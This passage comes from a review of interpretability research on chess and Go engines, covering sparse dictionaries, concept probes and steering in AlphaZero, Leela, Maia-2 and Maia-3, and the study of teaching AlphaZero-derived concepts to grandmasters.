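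Steering takes place in the original network, so these errors do not distort the measured effect of adding or removing a direction. But a pathway cannot include anything the dictionaries miss. Lin and colleagues do not report how well BT4 would play if the dictionaries replaced all its layers at once. Good scores for single layers are not enough to predict this, because Kamath and colleagues found that errors build up from layer to layer when they replaced attention layers or added dictionaries for those layers' outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that replacements with similar reconstruction errors can differ greatly in how much they change a model's predictions.

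Two tests would fill the gap. One is to run the fully replaced network on the mate puzzles and compare its accuracy with the original's 93.2 per cent. The other is to compute the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the share of influence from the input to the predicted token that passes only through features, not reconstruction errors. A low score would mean the pathways leave out much of how the network reaches its move.

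Lin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first sparse decomposition of a full transformer, covering both MLP and attention layers. That depends on what counts as a decomposition. The patch-free study of an Othello model already had a dictionary for the output of every attention and MLP layer, although those dictionaries described the outputs without replacing the computation. In the published version of the Lorsa paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an early attempt to make a whole toy transformer sparse. The same research group at Fudan University also released transcoders and Lorsa for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* (2026) presents these as "Complete Replacement Models", and its *Qwen3-1.7B* (2026) dates the release to April 2026, the same month as the paper on BT4. Lin and colleagues can more safely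 claim the first use of both transcoders and Lorsa on a strong chess network.

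## Features for plans and playing strength in chess and Go engines

A chess plan takes several moves to carry out, and playing strength can differ between two people looking at the same position. A network without search computes everything from the current position, so all its features are, strictly speaking, features of that position. It is therefore not obvious what a dictionary feature for a plan or for playing strength would be.

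A feature could represent a plan if it encodes future moves, such as a rook giving mate on h4 two moves from now. To show this, researchers would have to predict those moves better from the feature than from facts about the current board. Changing the feature should also change the later moves. A feature for playing strength is easier to define if the network takes a player's rating as an input. The feature's activation should then change with the rating when the position stays the same.

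### Factors in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) contains an early attempt to split a chess engine's activations into parts without using labels. AlphaZero's network processes a position through 20 convolutional blocks, each of which outputs 256 numbers, one per channel, for each of the 64 squares.

Most of the paper by McGrath and colleagues relies on labelled concepts. They trained linear probes for the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and for 116 concepts of their own, at every block and at many stages of training. In well-trained networks, probes at block 10 explained more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall evaluation. Probes for whether the opponent threatens mate in one became more accurate at deeper blocks. They concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without search.

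"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also examines how the network gained strength. Early in training, the difference in material was the best predictor of the network's value output. King safety and mobility became useful predictors only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between versions of the network without seeing these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material, and the one at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety.

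To look beyond their list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues added non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They stacked the 256-number vectors for all squares of 10,000 positions into a matrix **Z** with 640,000 rows and looked for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

**Z** ≈ **ΩF**

Each of the 36 rows of **F** is a factor, a pattern across the 256 channels. Each row of **Ω** holds 36 weights for one square. The method minimises the squared error ‖**Z** − **ΩF**‖² and requires every entry of **Ω** and **F** to be nonnegative. This constraint suits AlphaZero because a ReLU at the end of each block makes all activations nonnegative.

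If there are three channels and the two factors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), a square with activations (2, 3, 1) has a weight of 2 on the first factor and 1 on the second. Factors can only add to the total, so one can't cancel part of another.

The NMF factors resemble the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and their weights resemble feature activations. But with only 36 factors for 256 channels, NMF cannot undo superposition. If a block stores hundreds of features, most factors must blend several of them. The objective also does not penalise the number of factors a square uses, and finding the weights for a new position requires a separate minimisation instead of one pass through an encoder.

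McGrath and colleagues overlaid the factors' weights on the board and highlighted a few. Some show the diagonal moves available to the player or the opponent. In the first layer, these factors cover only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. Convolutions pass information only between nearby squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's move across the board. A factor in layer 3 counts how many opposing pieces can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another factor appears to rate the player's possible moves, with a high weight on an undefended enemy queen.

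These factors describe moves that are possible now, which are only one necessary ingredient of a plan. McGrath and colleagues looked for interpretable factors among 720, 36 per block, and could not explain most of those in later layers, where longer plans would be expected. They suggest that the number of factors may be wrong, that the later activations may no longer correspond to squares on the board, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without the earlier ones. They also say that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input, which they did not do for the factors.

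### Contrasting better and worse continuations

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used a dictionary to look for plans directly. The networks come from Leela Chess Zero and are convolutional, like AlphaZero's. From a starting position s₀, Poupart took one good continuation and several worse ones, an approach adapted from the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. The position after *t* moves is s⁺ in the good line and s⁻ in a worse one. The dictionary receives the activations for the starting position joined to those for the later position:

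**h⁺** = [**h**(s₀) ; **h**(s⁺)]  and  **h⁻** = [**h**(s₀) ; **h**(s⁻)]

Half of each vector is the same, so features that differ between the two must come from the later positions. The dictionary divides its features into a shared group **c** and a distinguishing group **d**, and training adds a contrastive loss:

‖**c⁺** − **c⁻**‖₁ + ‖**d⁺** ⊙ **d⁻**‖₁

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term pushes shared features to be equally active in both lines, so a shared feature with strengths 2 and 1 adds 1 to the loss. The second term pushes each distinguishing feature to be active in only one line, so a feature with strengths 3 and 0 adds nothing, while one with strengths 3 and 1 adds 3.

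The training objective has three other terms. The first is the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The second makes the shared features reconstruct the starting position alone. The third trains a linear probe to predict from the distinguishing features whether a position belongs to the good line. The resulting dictionary has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time, and explains 81 per cent of the variance.

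The method has a basic difficulty as a way to study planning, because the network computes **h**(s⁺) after receiving the later position. A feature active there need not reflect foresight at s₀. A distinguishing feature may also simply describe the position. If a knight reaches e5 in one line but not the other, a detector for a knight on e5 satisfies the contrastive loss perfectly. One could test for foresight by trying to predict the distinguishing features from the activations at s₀ alone, and by checking whether changing those activations changes which line the network prefers.

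The "good" lines here are ones that the network's own outputs rate highly without search, and nobody checked them with a strong engine. Poupart sampled them with a formula that combines those outputs, including the policy and the estimate of the result, but leaves out the visit counts that a real search would supply. In test matches against four versions of the network, none of the eight combinations Poupart reports did better on average than simply following the policy output.

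Poupart's sanity checks provide little evidence that the split worked. The probe for whether a position comes from a good line reached an F1 of 0.566 from the distinguishing features, 0.537 from the shared ones and 0.578 from both. (The accompanying text says that the shared features do better, but the printed scores show the opposite.) If good and worse lines are equally common, guessing at random gives a precision of 0.5, and always answering "good" gives an F1 of 0.67. The probe's precision with all features was 0.584, so the features carry only a little information about whether a line is good, even though training rewarded the distinguishing features for separating good lines from worse ones. The shared features should carry no such information, yet their F1 is almost as high as that of the distinguishing features.

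The checks also revealed unwanted features. Some shared features were active only on particular lines, as if the dictionary had memorised them. One feature was active mostly on the square a1, regardless of what was on it. Among the distinguishing features, 119 were active more than 10 per cent of the time.

Poupart built an automated taxonomy to organise the remaining features. It uses hierarchical clustering to group features that are active on similar inputs, then successively merges the groups into a tree. This produced clusters and many outliers, but the features in a cluster did not have similar directions. The taxonomy does not name the groups, so a person still has to look at the boards. Poupart gives two hand-picked examples of features, one that seems to concern piece safety and one that seems to concern rook threats by either side.

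Poupart claims to have found interpretable features linked to the network's plans, but the two examples could equally be features of single positions. He did not test whether changing the features changed the chosen moves, and he reports no comparison with the interpretability of an ordinary SAE's features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* measures how features active in the current position affect the move, and some of those features lie on squares that matter only a move later. That is better evidence of planning, although it covers only a few positions.

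### Features and ratings in Maia-2

Poupart also trained ordinary SAEs on a 10-layer Leela network at four stages of its training, each labelled with its rating. More features tended to be active in deeper layers and fewer in stronger versions, which Poupart tentatively attributes to training producing sharper features. But the number of active features depends on the size of the activations as well as on what they represent, and that size may differ between stages because each stage is a different network.

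Maia-2 allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same weights at every level. It is a transformer that predicts human moves from a position and both players' ratings, which it groups into 11 categories from below 1100 to at least 2000. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network plays worse at low ratings because it encodes less about the position or because it uses the same information differently.

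One study of Maia-2 used about 1.15 million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest rating, then switches to the best move as the rating rises and does not switch back. A blunder is a move that lowers the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. Linear probes were then trained for 172 concepts at every rating. Most concepts describe a piece on a particular square that has more attackers than defenders, and the rest include forks, pins and open files.

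The probes were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating, and those trained at the highest rating were about 93 per cent accurate on activations from the lowest. This weighs against the idea that Maia-2 stops representing threats when it imitates a novice. However, a program can compute all 172 concepts from the board position, which the network receives at every rating, and the study has no baseline from an untrained network. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from the input rather than from anything Maia-2 learned, a concern Garg also raised about Othello probes.

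Jiao and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on the MLP output of each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks, averaged over its eight tokens. They tried several sparsity penalties and dictionaries from 1 to 16 times as wide as the output. They chose the version whose best single features scored the highest AUROC on 93 labelled concepts, 64 about where pieces stand and 29 about other board properties. This is close to selecting by coverage. The chosen dictionaries have 16,384 features each.

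For each of the 172 concepts, they ranked features by how well each detected the concept at the middle rating. To steer the network, they multiplied the activations of the top *k* features in the second block by a factor α and replaced the MLP's output with the decoded result. They used training positions to choose *k* (from five values up to 20) and α (from four values up to 20) separately for each concept and rating. The table gives the share of held-out positions in which the network then chose the best move, averaged over the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. The last column is for a different method, which retrains only the network's output layer, once for each concept.

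| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Steering closed part of the gap between weak and strong play and, at the ratings where the network had been choosing wrongly, cut the share of blunders from 52.5 to 32.1 per cent. Multiplying an inactive feature by any factor leaves it at zero, so the method can work only if features for the concept are already active at the low rating. That supports Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that the network has the information but underuses it.

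The random-feature control is weak because most features in a sparse dictionary are probably inactive in any given position, and amplifying an inactive feature does nothing. Random features that are active in the same positions as the tested features would be a harder test.

The choice of positions also favours steering. Jiao and colleagues kept only positions in which the best move deals with the concept and the low-rated prediction does not. If a knight is under attack and the best move saves it, amplifying the features for an attacked knight should help. In other positions the best move ignores the threat, and the same edit might make play worse. When they tested the retrained output layers on positions chosen for other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the unchanged network from the second rating band upwards. They report no such test for steering, so the results do not show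 that the steered network is a stronger player overall.

The retrained layers did much better than steering, and still reached 80.0 per cent in the lowest band when trained only on activations from the highest rating. They had far more freedom than steering because each could adjust every weight between the network's final 1,024 numbers and its moves. Peng and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where fine-tuning also beat SAE features.

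Jiao and colleagues selected features for concepts on the board, not for playing strength, and used the rating only to set how strongly to amplify them. A direct search for playing-strength features would run the same positions through the dictionary at all 11 ratings and list the features whose activations change most. The study also does not cover plans, since every label comes from the current board. Jiao and colleagues leave concepts that depend on several moves to future work.

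### Skill and depth in Maia-3

Maia-3 also takes the rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how the score of one move changed. The study does not use a dictionary and mentions transcoders and SAEs only as tools for a future question, although Monroe and colleagues have already trained a transcoder on Maia-3.

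Litman summarised the results as a centre of mass, the average layer of all heads weighted by how much removing each one changed the score. For example, if removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6, removing one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2, and removing any other head has no effect, the centre is (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2)/0.8 = 3. For forks in which a knight attacks the king and queen, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper from the lowest rating to the highest. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. The centre moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces.

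Like good tactics, quiet moves and blunders came to depend on deeper heads as the rating rose, even when the network gave the blunders lower probabilities. For forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. For knight forks, two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. Litman suggests that the early head computes something basic and that more specialised heads contribute at higher ratings.

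This is compatible with the Maia-2 results, since the network could encode the same facts at every rating and process them more at higher ones. A dictionary could test that more directly. Litman wonders whether the network treats a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen, because the shift for knight forks (0.86 in the positions used for this comparison) exceeded the combined shifts for a check alone (0.40) and an attack on the queen alone (0.34). But there is no reason to expect average depths to add up. A better test would be to find a transcoder feature that is active only when the knight attacks both the king and the queen, then remove it and see whether the network stops preferring the fork. As with pairs of Othello squares, though, the dictionary may learn such a feature only because it lowers the sparsity penalty.

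### Go

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a sparse dictionary for KataGo or Leela Zero, the two leading open-source Go networks, though researchers have studied both with other methods.

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A group of connected stones survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group with every move and the defender keeps extending it, so the stones form a staircase across the board. The attacker captures the group if the staircase reaches the edge. A defending stone in the staircase's path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape.

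*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post from around 2023, examines how Leela Zero recognises ladders. The network has 40 blocks with 256 channels, and its input is little more than the last eight positions. On 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of about 40 per cent without a ladder breaker and 3 per cent with one. Replacing parts of one board's activations with those from its paired board showed that a single channel very early in the network is overwhelmingly important for this judgement.

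Individual channels in chess and Go networks seem easier to read than neurons in language models. In Leela Zero, a channel tends to keep its meaning from block to block. McGrath and colleagues found a channel in AlphaZero that tracked opposing pawns in the centre from the first layer to the last, but another changed from detecting an enemy bishop to responding to a knight on c3. Readable channels may have made a dictionary seem less urgent for Go, though nobody has tested how much one would add.

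The choice of network affects what a dictionary could discover. KataGo is probably stronger than Leela Zero, but its inputs, listed in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), include stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, and moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. A KataGo feature for ladders could therefore be a copy of the input, so the Leela Zero study chose not to use KataGo.

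One sparse account of KataGo, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), splits the value output for a single position into contributions from sets of stones rather than decomposing activations. An "and" interaction contributes only if all the stones in its set are on the board. A position with 10 stones has 1,024 possible sets, but the study reports that only a few contribute much, which makes the account sparse. Most of the extracted sets contain many stones, so they are hard to explain to a player. The analysis also covers one position at a time, whereas a dictionary feature would keep the same direction across all positions.

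Scoring a Go dictionary would also require a list of board properties. The colour of a stone is part of the input, so detecting it would show little. A program can easily count liberties, but a commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out that experts care about "fighting liberties", a looser idea of how long a group can survive in a fight. A network might track that with imperfect rules, and a feature could then look wrong when scored against the exact count. The commenter suggests studying eyes first. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two eyes is safe, so a network only has to count to two.

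Ladders would be the best test of a feature for a plan, because whether a simple ladder works depends on a long forced sequence of moves, and a program can compute the answer from the current board. A researcher could train a dictionary on Leela Zero, look for a feature that is active when the ladder works, and check it on boards with the ladder in new places and directions. Setting the feature to its value on a paired board, where the ladder has the opposite outcome, should then move the probability of the ladder move most of the way between the two boards' values of 40 and 3 per cent. The feature would also need to do better than the single channel that already accounts for much of the effect without a dictionary.

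## Chess concepts that grandmasters did not know

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that guide AlphaZero's chess but that even the best players lack. They extracted vectors from the network's activations, filtered them, and tested whether four grandmasters did better on puzzles after studying positions chosen with these vectors. They did not train a dictionary. A ladder would make a good test for a Go dictionary because players already know what it is, but a dictionary feature that stood for an unknown chess idea would need a test similar to the one with the grandmasters.

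Their example of such an idea comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, surprised both Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of its second game against Lee. Schut and colleagues wanted a systematic way to find more such ideas, without relying on people to notice them in games.

### Static and dynamic concepts

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that it helps to solve a task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, which is also the assumption behind linear probes.

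A static concept can be found in a single position. The board state properties used to score dictionaries, such as "my knight is on f3" and "I have a pinned piece", are all static. A dynamic concept is found in a sequence of positions and gives a reason for choosing that sequence.

In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8, and most players would continue the attack with Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen away from the attack so that White's pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that only this plan keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board.

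### Extracting a vector from the search

Schut and colleagues contrast the line that AlphaZero's search selects with lines that received a lower value estimate or fewer visits. The selected line may increase something useful, such as piece activity, or avoid something harmful, such as losing a piece. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

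Let **z**⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line. Let **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ be the activations after *t* moves of a rejected line that branches off at move *j*. The concept vector **v** is the solution of

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that **v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all *t* ≤ T and *j* ≤ T̃.

Here T is the length of the preferred line, and T̃ is usually T − 5, so that even the last rejected line continues for several moves after branching off. The inequality is reversed for a concept that the preferred line avoids. If the concept matters only to the player who is choosing, the constraints cover every second position. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries of **v** to zero.

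The problem as printed has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. It needs an extra condition, such as requiring the preferred line's reading to be higher by at least 1. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the activations of the preferred line minus those of the rejected line are (2, 1, 0) at one step and (2, −1, 1) at another. With that margin, the solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first neuron because it is higher in the preferred line at both steps.

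A vector that separates a preferred line of moves from rejected ones is easy to find, so its existence is weak evidence that the network has a concept. The layers used in the study have 16,384 neurons, while a preferred line of 10 moves, contrasted with five rejected lines, gives only about 50 constraints. Unless the differences between the lines happen to conflict, some vector will satisfy all the constraints, and it may describe only what is peculiar to one position.

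Schut and colleagues therefore look for other positions, called prototypes, that fit the same vector. They run AlphaZero's search on each candidate position and keep it if the preferred line again has the higher reading at every step. In a large enough collection, some positions would fit even a meaningless vector by luck. Consecutive positions in a line share most of their pieces, which makes such luck more common than it would be if the steps were independent.

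### How a concept vector differs from a dictionary feature

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and Schut and colleagues' method both minimise a sum of absolute values. An SAE's penalty applies to the feature activations, so it limits how many features describe one position but lets each feature's direction involve every neuron. Schut and colleagues' objective applies to the entries of the concept vector, which limits how many neurons define one concept. This suits a layer in which individual neurons have clear meanings. If AlphaZero stores a concept across thousands of neurons in superposition, the method will favour a vector that uses fewer neurons and happens to satisfy the constraints.

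Schut and colleagues also solve a separate problem for each concept, whereas an SAE learns thousands of features together by reconstructing the activations. A collection of concept vectors therefore does not account for everything in a layer, and it does not break a new position down into a few active concepts. Reconstruction error, L0 and loss recovered do not apply to it.

Concept vectors have the advantage of using the search, because they are built to separate lines that AlphaZero chooses from lines that it rejects. An ordinary SAE learns from activations alone, so a feature for a common pawn structure reduces its loss as much as an equally strong and frequent feature for a winning plan. Concept vectors share a weakness with Poupart's contrastive autoencoders, however. A vector that separates the lines may represent the positions they lead to and be absent when the network chooses the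 first move.

### The teachability filter

To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap that gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61 per cent. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting vectors could still be useless, so the first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn from a vector's prototypes.

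The weaker network, or student, is an earlier version of AlphaZero from the same training run. The teacher is the fully trained network. Schut and colleagues measure how often the two prefer the same move on a set of prototypes:

overlap = (number of positions where student and teacher rank the same move first) / (number of positions)

They choose the latest version whose overlap with the teacher is below 0.2, so that the student knows chess but seldom finds the move in question. They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and train the student to minimise

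Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training positions *x*. The KL divergence is zero if the two networks give every move the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. If the overlap then rises on the test positions, which the student has not seen, the student has learned something that generalises.

A student could improve simply because a stronger network is teaching it. Schut and colleagues therefore trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They report that a student taken from 16,000 steps into training learned the concept positions faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play.

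The student trained on prototypes improved more than the student trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. Prototypes may therefore be good teaching material for reasons beyond the concept they share, such as containing clear plans. The student was also a beginner. In McGrath and colleagues' study, Kramnik saw signs that the network understood material only after 16,000 steps, so if the two training runs are comparable, some of the gains may come from learning basic chess.

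Schut and colleagues state that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but their plotted baseline uses random positions instead. Prototypes of random vectors would also have passed the test of a consistently higher reading in the preferred line. Comparing them with prototypes of the real vectors would show how much the vector itself contributes to the learning.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the requirement that the overlap be below 0.2.

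### The novelty filter

The remaining concepts could be useful to a weak network but already familiar to people. To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer and each set of games, they stacked the activations into a matrix with one row per position. They used 17,184 positions so that even the widest matrices, with 16,384 columns, had more rows than columns.

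The rank of such a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. In layer 19, at the end of the main part of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, in the part that produces the policy, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. Schut and colleagues took the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games as a sign that they contain concepts absent from human games, and searched for concepts in these two layers.

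A greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games could also raise the rank. Schut and colleagues checked the network's input, where AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank than human games (728 against 730), and concluded that variety did not explain the difference. But the input's rank can stay the same when familiar elements appear in new combinations. If a set contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding (1, 1) leaves the rank at 2, but a neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 would give the next layer a new direction. The extra ranks could therefore reflect new combinations of ordinary elements rather than new ideas.

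For individual concepts, they used singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span each matrix, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. Let **u**ʰᵢ be these vectors for human games and **u**ᵃᵢ those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of a concept is

min_β ‖**v** − Σᵢ βᵢ**u**ʰᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σᵢ γᵢ**u**ᵃᵢ‖²,

where both sums run over the first *k* vectors and β and γ are the best-fitting coefficients. The score is the error in rebuilding the concept from human games minus the error from AlphaZero's games, so it is positive when AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. If **v** = (0.6, 0.8), the human vector is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the errors are 0.64 and 0.36 and the score is 0.28.

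Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed a further 27.1 per cent of the concepts. They report percentages rather than totals, but out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. A plot of novelty scores shows 120 concepts from layer 19. The 27.1 per cent must refer to a different set, because 27.1 per cent of 120 is 32.5, which is not a whole number of concepts.

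The novelty filter is lenient in one respect. The concept vectors come from AlphaZero's games, so they would probably fit the directions of those games a little better even if the ideas were familiar. Scoring vectors extracted in the same way from positions in grandmasters' games would show how large this advantage is. The filter also measures what grandmasters play, which may not include ideas they know but avoid.

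### Teaching four grandmasters

All four participants held or had held a world championship title and ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

In phase 1 of the study, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Each puzzle is a prototype, and its solution is the move that AlphaZero chose. In phase 2, the players studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player got different concepts, so the study covered 13 in total.

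| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

Schut and colleagues report a change of +6 for the fourth player, which would be correct for a score of 7 of 16. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

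### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the concepts includes a puzzle in which White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops the bishop towards the centre, while AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5. Black can attack the bishop with 9...h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked. The resulting position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

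The difference matters five moves later. AlphaZero's line continues 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4, where "O-O" means that Black castles. A black bishop now attacks White's queen on d4, but White plays 13.hxg4, capturing the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop together worth 6. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

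The solution to a second puzzle for the same concept is 21.Qd2, a quiet move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of White's king on b1. The grandmaster also missed this move and, after seeing the solution, called the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept in phase 1 and two of the four new ones in phase 3.

That improvement could easily be luck. The players solved a quarter of all puzzles in phase 1. If a player's chance of solving each puzzle stayed at a quarter throughout, the chance of solving none of four and then at least two of another four would be about 8 per cent. Among 13 concepts, about one such case would occur on average even without any learning.

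It is also hard to describe what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the player's own pieces. They fitted a graph relating concept vectors and found links to two human concepts, space (how much of the board a player controls) and recapturing. A reader of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post about the study, objected that luring a pawn to h6 has no visible connection with the queen move in the second puzzle. The blogger replied that the concept is a kind of mixture of easier concepts. One could test whether it is a single idea by mixing its puzzles with those for another concept and asking strong players to sort them after studying a few labelled examples of each.

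### Whether the players learned the concepts

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right (11 more puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and with a total gain of 11 that pattern gives an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure chance. A test that counts only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

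The players probably improved, but the reason is unclear because the study had no control group. Solving difficult puzzles is itself practice. The players may also have learned to distrust their first choice in phase 3, because in phase 2 they had seen many positions in which AlphaZero rejected the natural move for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for unobvious moves. That argument applies to ordinary games, in which the natural move is usually good. In these puzzles it was often wrong, so learning to avoid it would raise a player's score on any concept in the set. Adding some puzzles in which the natural move is correct would show whether a player had learned only to avoid it.

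Since each player studied different concepts, phase 3 could have included a better control: puzzles for concepts that only the other players had studied. Practice and general distrust of natural moves would raise a player's scores on both kinds of puzzle, while learning a particular concept would raise only the scores on the concepts studied. With four puzzles per concept and four players, this comparison would still be noisy, but it would test whether players had learned the particular concepts.

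Each concept also went to just one player, so a poor result could mean that the concept is difficult in general or only that this player found it difficult. Randomly assigning puzzles to phases prevents a consistent difference in difficulty between them, but with four puzzles in each phase, one unusually hard puzzle can change a concept's result. Answers are scored against AlphaZero's choice of move, so a strong alternative counts as a failure.

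Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They kept the group small because they thought only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn concepts beyond it.

### Unknown ideas and undervalued ones

A concept could be "new" because nobody has had the idea before, or because players know the idea but don't think of it in this kind of position, or think of it and wrongly judge it to be bad. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises another possible explanation for the missed moves, which is that players may not calculate far enough to see that the idea works.

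The 9.Bg5 example looks more like a known idea that players undervalue than an unknown one. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is standard, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and players have sacrificed queens for centuries. Schut and colleagues consider the combination of these ideas novel, and suggest that people decide too quickly which ideas are relevant to a position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material. AlphaZero also plays for the best result against perfect replies, whereas people may prefer moves that cause problems for a particular opponent. A grandmaster might therefore know of a plan and have practical reasons not to choose it.

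A short interview could separate some of these explanations. If the player who chose 9.Be3 saw the position after White's last recapture and thought Black was better, the error was in evaluation. If the player immediately preferred White, the difficulty was in finding the line. If the player had considered 9.Bg5 and rejected it, the idea was not missing. Schut and colleagues asked the players to summarise their thinking at every stage, so some of this evidence may already exist, but they do not share individual answers for privacy reasons.

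The novelty filter cannot make these distinctions because it compares games, not what players know, so an old idea that grandmasters seldom play could pass it. The concepts can still be useful, since a player who learns to use a neglected idea at the right moment plays better chess. But the evidence more strongly supports the claim that AlphaZero's preferences can help grandmasters reconsider certain positions than the claim that it holds concepts no human has.

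### Concept vectors in another chess network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues applied sparse concept vectors to a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six known concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), and did not teach concepts to anyone. Their study therefore tests the extraction method rather than the claim that networks know concepts grandmasters do not.

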